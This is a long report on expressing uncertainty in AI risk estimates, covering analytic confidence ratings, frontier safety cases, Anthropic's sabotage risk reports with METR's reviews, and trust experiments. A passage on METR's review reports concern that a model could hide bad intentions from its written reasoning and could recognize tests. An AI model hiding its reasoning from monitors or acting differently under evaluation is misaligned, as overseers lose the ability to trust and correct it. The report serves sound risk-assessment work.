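It is even harder to tell how firmly an expert holds a view from an agreement scale than from a percentage, because the expert may choose the middle answer after careful study or after none. Field also asked how familiar people were with the arguments, which is closer to Keynes's weight. Of the respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people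 overstate the risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

Field's survey also included a small test of how firmly participants held their views. Each participant read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about powerful technology and one an ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. On average they became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. It may only show that a few minutes' reading is weak evidence, or that some participants became more worried and others less, so the changes largely cancelled out.

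## Confidence ratings attached to estimates

Intelligence analysts often give a probability and separately rate their confidence in it as high, moderate or low. This rating, called analytic confidence, describes how strong the basis for the judgment is. People easily confuse it with the probability, because in everyday speech "I'm confident it will rain" means that rain is likely.

Suppose an analyst tells a minister that a foreign government has likely stolen a leading AI model. She puts the probability at 70%, with low confidence. The minister could take this to mean any of these:

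- The probability is 70%, but little evidence supports it.
- The probability is 70% today, but it may soon change.
- The probability is really lower than 70%, because the analyst isn't sure of it.
- The analyst doesn't believe that the theft happened.

If an emergency response is worth its cost at any probability above 60%, a minister who accepts the analyst's 70% estimate should order it. A minister who expects the estimate to change might wait a week, and one who lowers it to 55% because the evidence is thin would do nothing. Lowering it is probably a mistake, because the analyst should already have allowed for the thin evidence when she chose 70%, and the minister would be counting that weakness twice.

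*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) describes a case from 2002, when American intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. This could have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that the probability was nearer 60% and most analysts thought this judgment was right. There was little discussion at the time of which meaning was intended.

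Later guidelines from two American intelligence bodies define confidence by several factors, including the quantity and quality of information, gaps in knowledge and the potential for deception. It is hard to see how an analyst should combine these on a single scale. Counting sources can also mislead, since one decisive source may be enough.

### Three kinds of confidence

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts, each with its own use for a decision maker.

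The reliability of available evidence is the extent to which an estimate rests on evidence about the particular case rather than on the analyst's starting assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she is very unlikely to have a rare disease because few people have it. After a battery of tests, the doctor might give the same low probability based on much more reliable evidence. Expected utility theory treats the two estimates alike. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability matters mainly for ethics and politics, because many people believe that a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence.

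They illustrate this with a suspected Syrian nuclear reactor. In 2007 the head of the CIA told President Bush that it was surely part of a weapons program, but that he could give this judgment only "with low confidence" because nobody had found the program's other parts. Bush decided not to attack, since his policy required an imminent threat. The example is imperfect, because analysts also thought the reactor was years away from producing material for weapons. The threat would not have been imminent even if they had been highly confident.

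The range of reasonable opinion is the extent to which informed people could differ about the right probability. When the CIA was looking for Osama bin Laden, the head of its search team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. President Obama asked why, and the deputy director explained that the mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. A wide range can prompt a leader to ask why estimates differ, and may make a decision harder to defend in public. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change likewise rates agreement separately from evidence.

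Responsiveness to new information is how much the analyst expects further study to change the estimate. It is close to an expected update, but it depends on how much time and money the decision maker can spend. In the fall of 2010, Obama asked for more intelligence about the compound where Osama bin Laden was suspected of living. By the following spring, officials had run out of practical ways to get it, and waiting risked letting the occupants leave. Obama ordered the raid although nobody had confirmed who lived there.

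An estimate can therefore deserve low confidence in one sense and high confidence in another. Any estimate of the probability of a war between the United States and China by 2030 relies heavily on speculation, and reasonable people will disagree about it. But more study would probably not change it much, so there is little reason to wait for a better one.

### Do people use the distinctions?

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this in August 2016 on 223 national security professionals in mid-career training at the National War College. About a third came from civilian agencies and 12% were military officers from other countries. The response rate was 88%.

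Each participant read about three proposals: a raid to free five hostages, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, and restrictions on air travel after reports of a plot. The researchers randomly varied the probability that the hostages were in the compound (60% or 75%), that the man was a high-ranking terrorist (80% or 95%) or that the plot was real (10% or 25%). They also varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether they thought their assessment could change substantially with more investigation. Participants then rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale. The supplement to *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* gives the average effects:

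| Change in the scenario | Approve the action | Gather more information first | Ethically problematic | Hard to defend in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 15 points higher | +0.82 | −0.53 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Much reliable evidence, not little | +0.25 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.46 |
| Minimal disagreement, not significant | +0.39 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| Assessment unlikely to change | +0.27 | −0.59 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

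The three confidence statements together raised support for action by 0.91 points, about as much as the extra 15 percentage points of probability did. Their effect on whether participants wanted more information was two and a half times as large as that of the extra probability. Nine of the twelve confidence effects were statistically significant. The exceptions were the effect of reliable evidence on approval (p = 0.06) and the effects of responsiveness on the ethical and public ratings. Some of the smaller effects also lost significance under a different statistical model.

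As the researchers had predicted, responsiveness mattered most for the choice between acting and waiting. Disagreement also had its largest effect on that choice, though they had expected it to matter most for ethics and politics. When the analysts thought their assessment could change, participants' desire for more information averaged 5.3 out of 7 if the analysts disagreed and 5.2 if they didn't. When the assessment was unlikely to change, disagreement raised the rating from 4.3 to 5.0. Participants may have considered disagreement only when they didn't expect to learn anything by waiting. That would be sensible, but by a rough calculation from the published averages, the pattern is only just statistically significant.

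The sizes of these effects depend on the wording, because "a large amount of reliable evidence" is not a fixed quantity. Real decisions also involve pressures that a short survey leaves out. The experiment shows that professionals respond to all three kinds of information, but it doesn't show that they decide better with three ratings than with one, because it had no version in which analysts gave a single confidence label.

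The second experiment tested whether ordinary people could produce such ratings. Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 1,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each answered ten of 20 forecasting questions, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the presidency. The paper dates the survey to June 2017 but treats the 2016 election as a future event, so the survey probably took place in 2016. For each probability, participants used five-point scales to rate whether they had reliable information to defend it, whether reasonable people could give substantially different answers, and whether further study could substantially change their own answer.

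Participants gave the same rating on all three scales for only 17% of forecasts. The correlations between the scales ran from 0.27, between evidence and the range of opinion, to 0.53, between the range of opinion and responsiveness. The differences also followed a pattern. For example, participants reported unusually good evidence about Clinton's chances and did not expect to change their minds, but they thought reasonable people could easily disagree. Across the questions, 65% of such departures from what their other answers would predict were statistically significant.

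However, consistent answers can still be wrong. Participants took the survey only once, so it can't show whether the estimates they called stable would have changed less. They also rated their evidence about one point higher when they gave 0% or 100% than when they gave 50%, other things being equal. That may be because good evidence often leads to extreme probabilities, or because some people were still treating probability and confidence as the same thing.

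### An AI estimate with three ratings

Adviser B, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, could use this format. Suppose he began at 5%, and the evidence he has seen roughly doubled the odds. The same evidence would take someone who began at 1% to about 2%, and someone who began at 20% to about 35%. He could write:

> I put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 10%. The **reliability of the evidence is low**. I started at 5% and the evidence has only about doubled that, so my estimate depends heavily on where I started. The **range of reasonable opinion is wide**, because well-informed people who started elsewhere could defend anything from 2% to 35%. The estimate's **responsiveness to new information is high**. There is a 20% chance that I will say 30% two years from now and an 80% chance that I will say 5%, depending mainly on whether developers can control AI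 systems that outperform human experts.

The reasons for the ratings are more useful than the labels. "Low", "wide" and "high" all indicate low confidence, which could easily confuse someone who saw only the three words. The first two ratings are also connected. The evidence is weak because it does not outweigh people's different starting points, and the range is wide mainly for the same reason.

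### Confidence in safety cases

AI developers often use "confidence" in another sense. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) treat confidence as the probability that the argument adequately supports its main claim. They give the analogy of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun come true 19 times out of 20, and who can therefore be 95% confident in the next one. An intelligence analyst would call that 95% the probability of sun, and could have high or low confidence in that estimate.

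The two meanings are easier to confuse when the claim itself contains a probability. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the risk of a catastrophe is no more than 1%. If the risk is 50% when that claim is wrong, Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments gives an overall risk of up to 3.45%.

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence for one part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. For the claim to hold, the developer must detect the attack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and shut the system down within one more. Each of these three steps has a probability based on evidence and another for an assumption behind that evidence, such as that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency. A seventh probability covers the assumption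 that the steps follow one another without delay.

If the seven components are given illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives a confidence of only 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each component, which comes to 150%, so it guarantees no confidence. To reach 95% by either method, each component would need a probability of about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach this for claims about new AI systems, and a whole safety case has many more than seven components.

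Multiplication also assumes that the components are independent and all necessary. A more thorough developer who lists an extra assumption will get a lower score, even if the argument already relied on that assumption. Two separate arguments for the same claim could raise confidence, but this calculation cannot account for them.

Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one a positive view. The developers of the method recommend using its results mainly for comparison. In the example, settling a doubt about how quickly the company would notice an attack raises confidence from 17% to 25%, while settling one about the shutdown drill raises it only to 20%. A safety team can use this difference to decide which doubt to investigate first, even if the 17% itself is not credible.

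Barrett and colleagues recommend giving executives a chart that separately shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence. The chart gives much the same information as the first two of Friedman and Zeckhauser's ratings. It doesn't show how much the assessment might change with another month of testing, which an executive choosing between release and delay would want to know.

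### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published several assessments that express both risk and confidence in words. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. They were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection.

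Bowman and colleagues did not attach a number to either phrase in their summary. Suppose "moderately confident" means 80% for each claim. The chance that both are wrong is then 4% if they are independent, and could be as high as 20% if they tend to be wrong together. At 95% for each, those figures fall to 0.25% and 5%. Bowman and colleagues did not consider the two claims sufficient alone, and also examined specific ways sabotage could happen.

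Their confidence rests on staff members' judgment of evidence such as capability tests, alignment audits, the model's observed behavior and the safeguards around it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rated each major claim on the adequacy of the information, the rigor of the analysis and whether METR agreed. METR defined its ratings by their consequences. For example, an issue was "critical" only if it made METR significantly disagree with the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

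METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought some of the supporting conclusions might be overconfident. Anthropic had relied partly on the model's written reasoning to reveal bad intentions, and METR thought the model could have learned to hide them without writing anything down. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong, which would have shown readers how responsive the assessment was. One part of the assessment changed during the review. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, then investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

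In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's reviewers did not think the report adequately supported this (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). By August Anthropic called the risk low and, according to Webull, was less confident in its assessment than before. It had also become less sure how much AI was speeding up its own research, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. The change from "very low" to "low" does not by itself show whether Anthropic now thought a catastrophe more probable or was just less sure.

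The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also shows how several weak claims can support a strong one. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed "very unlikely", and supports this with four claims that use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". That can be reasonable if the evidence comes from independent sources. Suppose someone starts at a probability of 50%, and two pieces of evidence would each lower it to 20% alone, while two others would each lower it to 35%. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the result could stay near 20%. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

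Outside reviewers can agree with a risk rating but disagree with the judgments behind it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered by the August report was low. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, while Anthropic believed they had not.

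The public cannot easily judge that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Reviewers also had different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, while METR's reviewers of the research section saw extensive other data. An endorsement from reviewers who saw more evidence should count for more, even if both reviews use the same words.

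### One label or three

A single confidence label combines things a decision maker may need to distinguish. Adviser A appears twice in this table because her steady 10% could come from thorough study or from knowing little.

| Adviser | Reliable evidence | Reasonable range | Expected change in two years | Likely single label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, after thorough study | Much | Narrow | None | High confidence |
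| A, if she knows little | Little | Wide | None | Low confidence |
| B | Little | Wide | Large | Low confidence |

A rating of "low confidence" would not distinguish B from an adviser who knows little and expects to learn nothing, although only B gives the government a reason to wait.

Three ratings may still be more than busy readers will use, especially if an assessment contains dozens of claims. METR's review of the pilot report covered 16 claims, and ten of them received the best rating in every column. Most of the useful information was in the few exceptions and the written explanations. The officials in Friedman and Zeckhauser's study took in three statements at once, but each official read only three short scenarios.

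An analyst who has room for only one rating can add the main reason for it. A short clause distinguishes "10%, with low confidence, because I expect important test results within two years" from "10%, with low confidence, because there is little evidence and I expect no more soon". Without the reason, both would read "10%, low confidence".

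## How audiences respond to points, ranges and stated confidence

A minister can misunderstand an adviser's estimate even when he explains exactly how firm it is. If he says "5% to 30%", she may trust him less, assume he really means 30%, or put off a decision she would otherwise have made. Most people who hear about AI risk get the number from a news story and can't ask what the speaker meant.

Psychologists have studied how people respond to point estimates, ranges and stated confidence, but with numbers unrelated to AI catastrophe. Many of their experiments used measured facts, such as unemployment figures. Fewer used forecasts of single events, which are more like estimates of AI risk.

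### Trust in a number with a range around it

Experts often worry that people will stop trusting a number once they hear how uncertain it is. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In one, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Everyone saw an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

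| What people saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no significant difference to either kind of trust, while the verbal caveat reduced both. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat lowered it by 0.55. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the bare estimate would trust the number more than a randomly chosen reader of the range would about 54% of the time, barely above chance. For the caveat, the figure is 65%.

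Readers trusted a range more when it came with a best estimate. In another of the experiments, about 1,200 people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000. Adding a range of 17,000 to 215,000, which is proportionally wider than B's 5% to 30%, lowered trust in the number by 0.10 points, which was not a significant difference. Giving the same range without the 116,000 lowered trust by about half a point. People often state a range for AI risk without their best guess, and this result is another reason to include it.

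Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website, with 1,531 readers of an article about unemployment. Some readers saw a rate of 3.9% followed by the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%". They thought the figure slightly less certain than other readers did, but trusted it just as much. These readers already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7 for trustworthiness, and they might be less forgiving of a range given by an AI company's employee.

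Readers may not take the width of a range as a sign of how firm an estimate is. When the researchers halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure, people did not rate the wider range as significantly more uncertain. However, even the widest range went only about 10% either side of the estimate, and few people know how precise unemployment figures usually are. They might more easily notice the difference between "9% to 11%" and "2% to 40%".

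Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in that number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.26. The range did not significantly affect trust in the people who produced the number.

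Kerr and colleagues then surveyed 2,309 British adults to compare facts with forecasts. Some people saw the average number of daily deaths over the past week, and others saw a forecast of 591 a day for the coming week. Adding a range to either number (371 to 1,081 for the forecast) did not significantly reduce trust. The verbal caveat again reduced trust in the number.

This extends the finding to forecasts, but only to week-ahead forecasts that researchers had calculated from recent deaths. Kerr and colleagues also mention a conflicting earlier study, in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths instead of a single number. In their own experiments, admitting uncertainty never increased trust, so advisers should not expect to gain trust by admitting it.

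A loss of trust can be the right response. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that people who had never considered that a number might be uncertain can reasonably rely on it less once they know. Someone who considers his own 10% estimate a rough guess should want readers to treat it as one. A verbal warning alone may achieve that better than a range, but it doesn't show how far off the estimate might be.

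An older set of studies is more relevant to AI risk. In *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010) showed people mock intelligence reports that combined written evidence with a probability or a range of probabilities. In hindsight, participants blamed forecasters less and found them more credible if they had given a range. This gives forecasters a selfish reason to use wide ranges, since it is hard to blame anyone for a forecast of 5% to 60%, whatever happens.

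### What people imagine inside a range

Readers who trust a range still have to decide which numbers inside it are most likely. Three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) found that people differ a great deal in how they do this. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, participants chose between three descriptions of a range. About as many thought that every value was equally likely as thought that the middle values were most likely, and only a few thought that the ends were. The answers were similar whether the range described a quantity, such as a temperature, or the probability of an event.

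Adviser B's range would mislead nearly all of these people, because he expects to end up at one end of it, probably at 5%. A reader who imagines an even spread, or a peak in the middle, will think his average is 17.5% instead of 10%.

People also tend to put their best estimate near the midpoint of their own ranges. *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (Smithson, 2015) reanalyzed a survey from 24 countries in which people read sentences from climate reports containing phrases like "very likely", then gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the writers meant. The best estimate was within five percentage points of the midpoint 75% of the time. This is partly automatic, because every value in a narrow range is close to its midpoint, but the midpoint did better than the two alternatives Smithson tried.

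A reader's best estimate can depend heavily on where they think a range came from. Two alternatives to the midpoint treat the ends of the range as betting prices that a bookmaker has adjusted to make a profit. For a range of 5% to 30%, one formula assumes a fixed profit margin and gives a best estimate of 6.7%, while the other assumes something like a tax on gains and gives 24%. Smithson argues that neither answer is irrational, so a reader who departs from the midpoint isn't necessarily being optimistic or pessimistic.

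When given a range for a risk, many people seem to believe the highest number. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an early study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic. Participants read that a chemical in drinking water most likely gave people a one in a million chance of cancer, but that the true risk could be anywhere from zero to ten in a million. About half thought the highest number was correct. The study used a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), so the proportion may not hold for the general public.

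*Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* reports that another researcher found the same preference for the upper limit, while a further study found mixed results. It also notes that people often attribute a range to the experts' incompetence or self-interest. Someone who suspects officials of playing down a danger has a reason to believe the highest figure they admit to. Such a reader would take B's "5% to 30%" to mean 30%, which is three times B's estimate.

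People's existing beliefs can also affect which end of a range they choose. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews affected which values in a range they thought likely. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for numeracy and reasoning ability. If people read AI risk estimates in the same way, B's range could leave a worried reader thinking of 30% and a skeptical one thinking of 5%, and both would feel that B had confirmed their views.

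This seems to conflict with another result from van der Bles and colleagues. In their experiment on migration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the numbers less, but a range affected their trust no differently from anyone else's. However, the experiment didn't measure which values in the range people believed, and two readers can trust a range equally but believe different values within it.

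Making the correct interpretation clear is a fairly simple remedy. It weakened motivated reading in Dieckmann and colleagues' research, and the food safety guidance says that a graph eliminated such reading in one case. Giving a best estimate and a confidence level also made people less likely to assume that all values were equally likely or that the extremes were especially likely. This would help most forecasters, but B's best guess lies between two values that are more likely, so he would need to add a sentence such as "I'll probably end up near 5%, but there is a one in five chance that I'll end up near 30%."

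A forecaster who gives a range shouldn't assume that expert readers can do without a sentence explaining how probability is distributed within it. In studies from 2015, more numerate people were more likely to imagine a peak in the middle, but *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* found that they were more likely to infer a roughly even spread.

### Words, numbers and risky decisions

Some intelligence analysts avoid giving probabilities as numbers because they fear that leaders will mistake a guess for a calculation and act too boldly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this fear in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Participants read fictional proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local security forces, with the chances given either in words or in numbers. For example, some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected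 location, and others read that there was a 65% chance.

The participants were 208 national security officials at the National War College, 199 students in a second military program and 1,458 people online. They rated their support for each proposal on a seven-point scale.

| Participants | Proposals | Change in support with numbers instead of words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10, not significant |
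| 199 military students | Hostage rescue at 65% only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All | −0.45 |

Numbers did not make people bolder, as had been feared, and often made them more cautious. In the second military group, support for waiting for more information also rose, from 3.14 to 4.11. Both changes in that group were about half a standard deviation.

The two groups of officials look very different in the table mostly because the second group read only one proposal. In the same hostage case, with the same 65% figure, support fell by 0.92 points among the War College officials and by 0.98 among people online. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the case than on the audience. It was much smaller in the most favorable version of the hostage case, in which analysts thought the hostages were "very likely", or 80% likely, to be there.

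Some participants may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%. If so, the number made them more cautious by correcting that misunderstanding, not because numbers inherently encourage caution. Numbers did not seem to confuse people more than words did, since those who read numbers reported slightly, though not significantly, more confidence in their decisions.

It is hard to know what this implies for AI. The number in the experiment was the chance that a risky action would succeed, so a cautious person would wait. An AI risk estimate gives the chance of a disaster, and governments disagree about what caution requires. Faced with the same uncertainty, one minister might delay a costly regulation until she had more evidence, while another might impose it now. The experiment also compared words with single numbers, so it can't show whether a range would have made people more cautious still.

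In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked people to estimate probabilities themselves, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. People who answered in numbers were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases, especially if they were already poor forecasters. A number may therefore be clearer to the listener but more extreme than the speaker's evidence justifies.

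Confidence labels can also affect decisions, but not always as the speaker intends. The officials in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* responded sensibly to full sentences about evidence and expected changes, but short labels may work less well. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people made decisions from temperature forecasts, some of which came with a statement that the forecaster had low confidence. Researchers measured the temperature at which each person's decision switched. When participants saw the low-confidence statement, 27% to 35% became more cautious by more than one degree Fahrenheit, about a third barely changed, and 32% to 41% took more risk.

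Some participants may have reacted this way because they thought that low confidence in a forecast of cold weather meant it would probably be warmer. A minister could make the same mistake with "10%, low confidence" by concluding that the AI risk was probably below 10%.

### Experts who disagree and experts who are jointly unsure

Suppose one expert says a medicine helps 30% of patients and another says 70%. Now suppose both say "somewhere from 30% to 70%". The lowest and highest figures are the same in both cases. The psychologist Michael Smithson calls the first case conflict and the second ambiguity, and his 2015 review concludes that people generally prefer ambiguous experts who agree over precise experts who disagree.

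In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, Zhu, Shou and colleagues (2025) asked 100 British and American adults to consider a medicine, a gamble, a stock and a pair of headphones, with estimates from two online bloggers. Participants rated the bloggers' credibility out of 100 and chose repeatedly between the uncertain option and one with a known probability. The researchers adjusted that probability until the participant was roughly indifferent between the two options.

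| What the bloggers said | Credibility | Known probability that people thought equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Both said 30% to 70% | 41 | 45% |
| One said 30%, the other 70% | 24 | 38% |

If people had used the midpoint, both known probabilities would have been 50%. Vagueness therefore lowered the known probability by about 5 percentage points, and disagreement lowered it by about 7 more. The first reduction is an example of ambiguity aversion, the preference for known probabilities that Ellsberg showed with his urn problem, though some of it may be distrust of bloggers. Credibility differed between the two conditions by about 0.8 standard deviations for each product, which is a large difference, and preference differed by between 0.42 and 0.64.

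A second experiment, with 195 people, used only the medicine and varied who gave the estimates. Disagreement lowered the equivalent probability by about 5 points, while having politicians instead of doctors as the sources lowered it by 10. Still, 36% of participants thought the conflicting sources were at least as credible as the agreeing ones.

People show a similar pattern when choosing advisers. *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes* describes an experiment in which participants chose which group of experts to hire. Calculations from the paper's statistical model give a typical participant who read a summary of the experts' views about a 10% chance of choosing vague experts over precise ones who agreed, and about a 29% chance of choosing conflicting experts over vague ones.

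Zhu and colleagues explain the loss of credibility by people's assumption that there is only one truth, so if two sources contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This rule works well for the length of a bridge but less well for the probability of a one-off event, because two people with different evidence can reasonably hold different credences.

Public estimates of AI risk mostly conflict with each other. Of the two expert panels described earlier, an audience would probably find the one that agreed on 10% more credible than the one split between 2% and 18%. A journalist could make the split panel sound more credible by reporting that "experts put the risk at 2% to 18%", but only by hiding their disagreement.

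These results may not fully apply to a risk of 10%. Zhu and colleagues chose 30% and 70% partly because people often prefer vague odds to known ones when the likelihood is low. But *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* cites evidence that people dislike conflict especially strongly at low and high probabilities. So when a risk is small, open disagreement might badly damage an expert's reputation even if shared vagueness does no harm. In most of the experiments, the uncertain event was also a good one, such as a medicine working, and people might respond differently to the probability of a disaster.

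### How close the experiments come to AI risk

The experiments differ in how much their numbers resemble an estimate of AI catastrophe.

| What people read about | Kind of number | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, migration, tigers and past warming | Measured fact | Trust |
| COVID-19 hospital care and current deaths | Measured fact | Trust |
| COVID-19 deaths in the coming week | Forecast from a model | Trust |
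| Cancer risk from drinking water | Estimated rate | Which number people believed |
| Temperatures | Forecast of a recurring event | Decisions |
| A new medicine or pair of headphones | Share of a group | Credibility and preference |
| Hostage rescue or drone strike | Judgment about a single case | Decisions |
| Mock intelligence reports | Judgment about a single case | Blame and credibility |

The best evidence on trust comes from large samples, but it mostly concerns facts that statisticians measure by an established method. The experiments on single cases are closer to AI risk, but the cases were fictional, and the probabilities in the hostage cases, 50% to 80%, were far above most estimates of AI catastrophe. The 2018 study of confidence ratings came closest to those estimates, with a 10% or 25% chance of a terrorist plot.

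None of these studies used an AI risk estimate. A researcher could easily run one that did, by showing people the same forecast as "10%", "5% to 30%, with a best guess of 10%" or "10%, which I expect to change within two years". The researcher could then ask what they think the speaker believes, how they think the speaker arrived at the forecast and what the government should do.

### The argument over Hubinger's number

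In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Commentators objected to the number as much as to the message. Their responses are opinions about how audiences react, and nobody in the exchange measured those reactions.

Jake Gold, an engineer who works on AI infrastructure, argued in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that a probability implies both expertise and evidence. He wrote that most non-technical people will assume that "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic is an expert estimate. He also pointed out that during the pandemic epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, whereas nobody has seen an AI cause an extinction. Gold accepted that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he objected to publishing them and thought researchers could warn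 the public without a number.

The journalist Amanda Shendruk called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), she argued that readers have no method to examine, so they trust the number because of the speaker's reputation. She also thought that averaging many such guesses only produces another guess.

Her article shows how easily details change in retelling. She quoted Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later described his estimate as the chance of extinction "by 2030", which is less than half as long. If the risk were the same every year and came to 10% over a decade, the cumulative risk by the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%.

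Harford objected instead that even an accurate number can distract people from a more useful question. He told a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a minister who hears only "10%" learns nothing about how AI might cause a catastrophe or what could prevent it.

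Gold's advice to drop the number has a drawback, though. *Communicating Uncertainty* (Fischhoff, 2012) describes a survey from October 2005, when many people feared a bird flu pandemic. Public health experts mostly put the chance that the virus would spread efficiently between people within three years at around 10%. Technology experts, intelligent outsiders to the subject, gave higher figures. Fischhoff thinks they probably saw how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability must be high. A researcher who sounds alarmed and gives no number could likewise leave people thinking the risk is well above his own estimate.

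In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (November 2026), the blogger Dean Valentine tried to explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. When AI researchers state a probability, they often mean only to report their own degree of belief. But most probabilities that the public sees, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that this one does too. Valentine compared this to a financial adviser who says that your savings have a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, then admits that he guessed. You would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

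Valentine compared four ways for someone with a 20% estimate to phrase it, and found a drawback in each.

| Approach | What the speaker would say | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Explain everything | There are no good models and researchers disagree, but if forced to choose, 20% | People usually quote the number without the explanation |
| Use words | There is "a small but serious chance" | Listeners don't get the estimate |
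| Cite a survey | The median researcher gave a certain figure, with error bars | It isn't the speaker's own answer |
| Decline to give a number | The uncertainty is too deep for a figure, but the risk is far too high | It conveys hardly anything |

The drawback of using words may be worse than Valentine suggests. Fischhoff recounts how the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia in 1951. They had all approved the phrase, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If the people who wrote a phrase disagree that much about its meaning, a newspaper reader is unlikely to infer a 20% estimate from it.

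Explaining everything seems the best of the four options for a listener who hears the whole statement. The trust experiments suggest that a verbal caveat will make people rely less on the 20%, which the speaker should want, since he has just said that there are no good models. Declining to give a number also warns people, but leaves them nothing to plan with.

A caveat probably has to be short and right next to the number for people to quote both together. "Maybe 20%, but that's a guess" is harder to cut than a separate sentence about models. Even then, people may drop the caveat. Hubinger's only qualification was the ">" before "10%", and at least one headline left it out.

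## When firmness should change a policy decision

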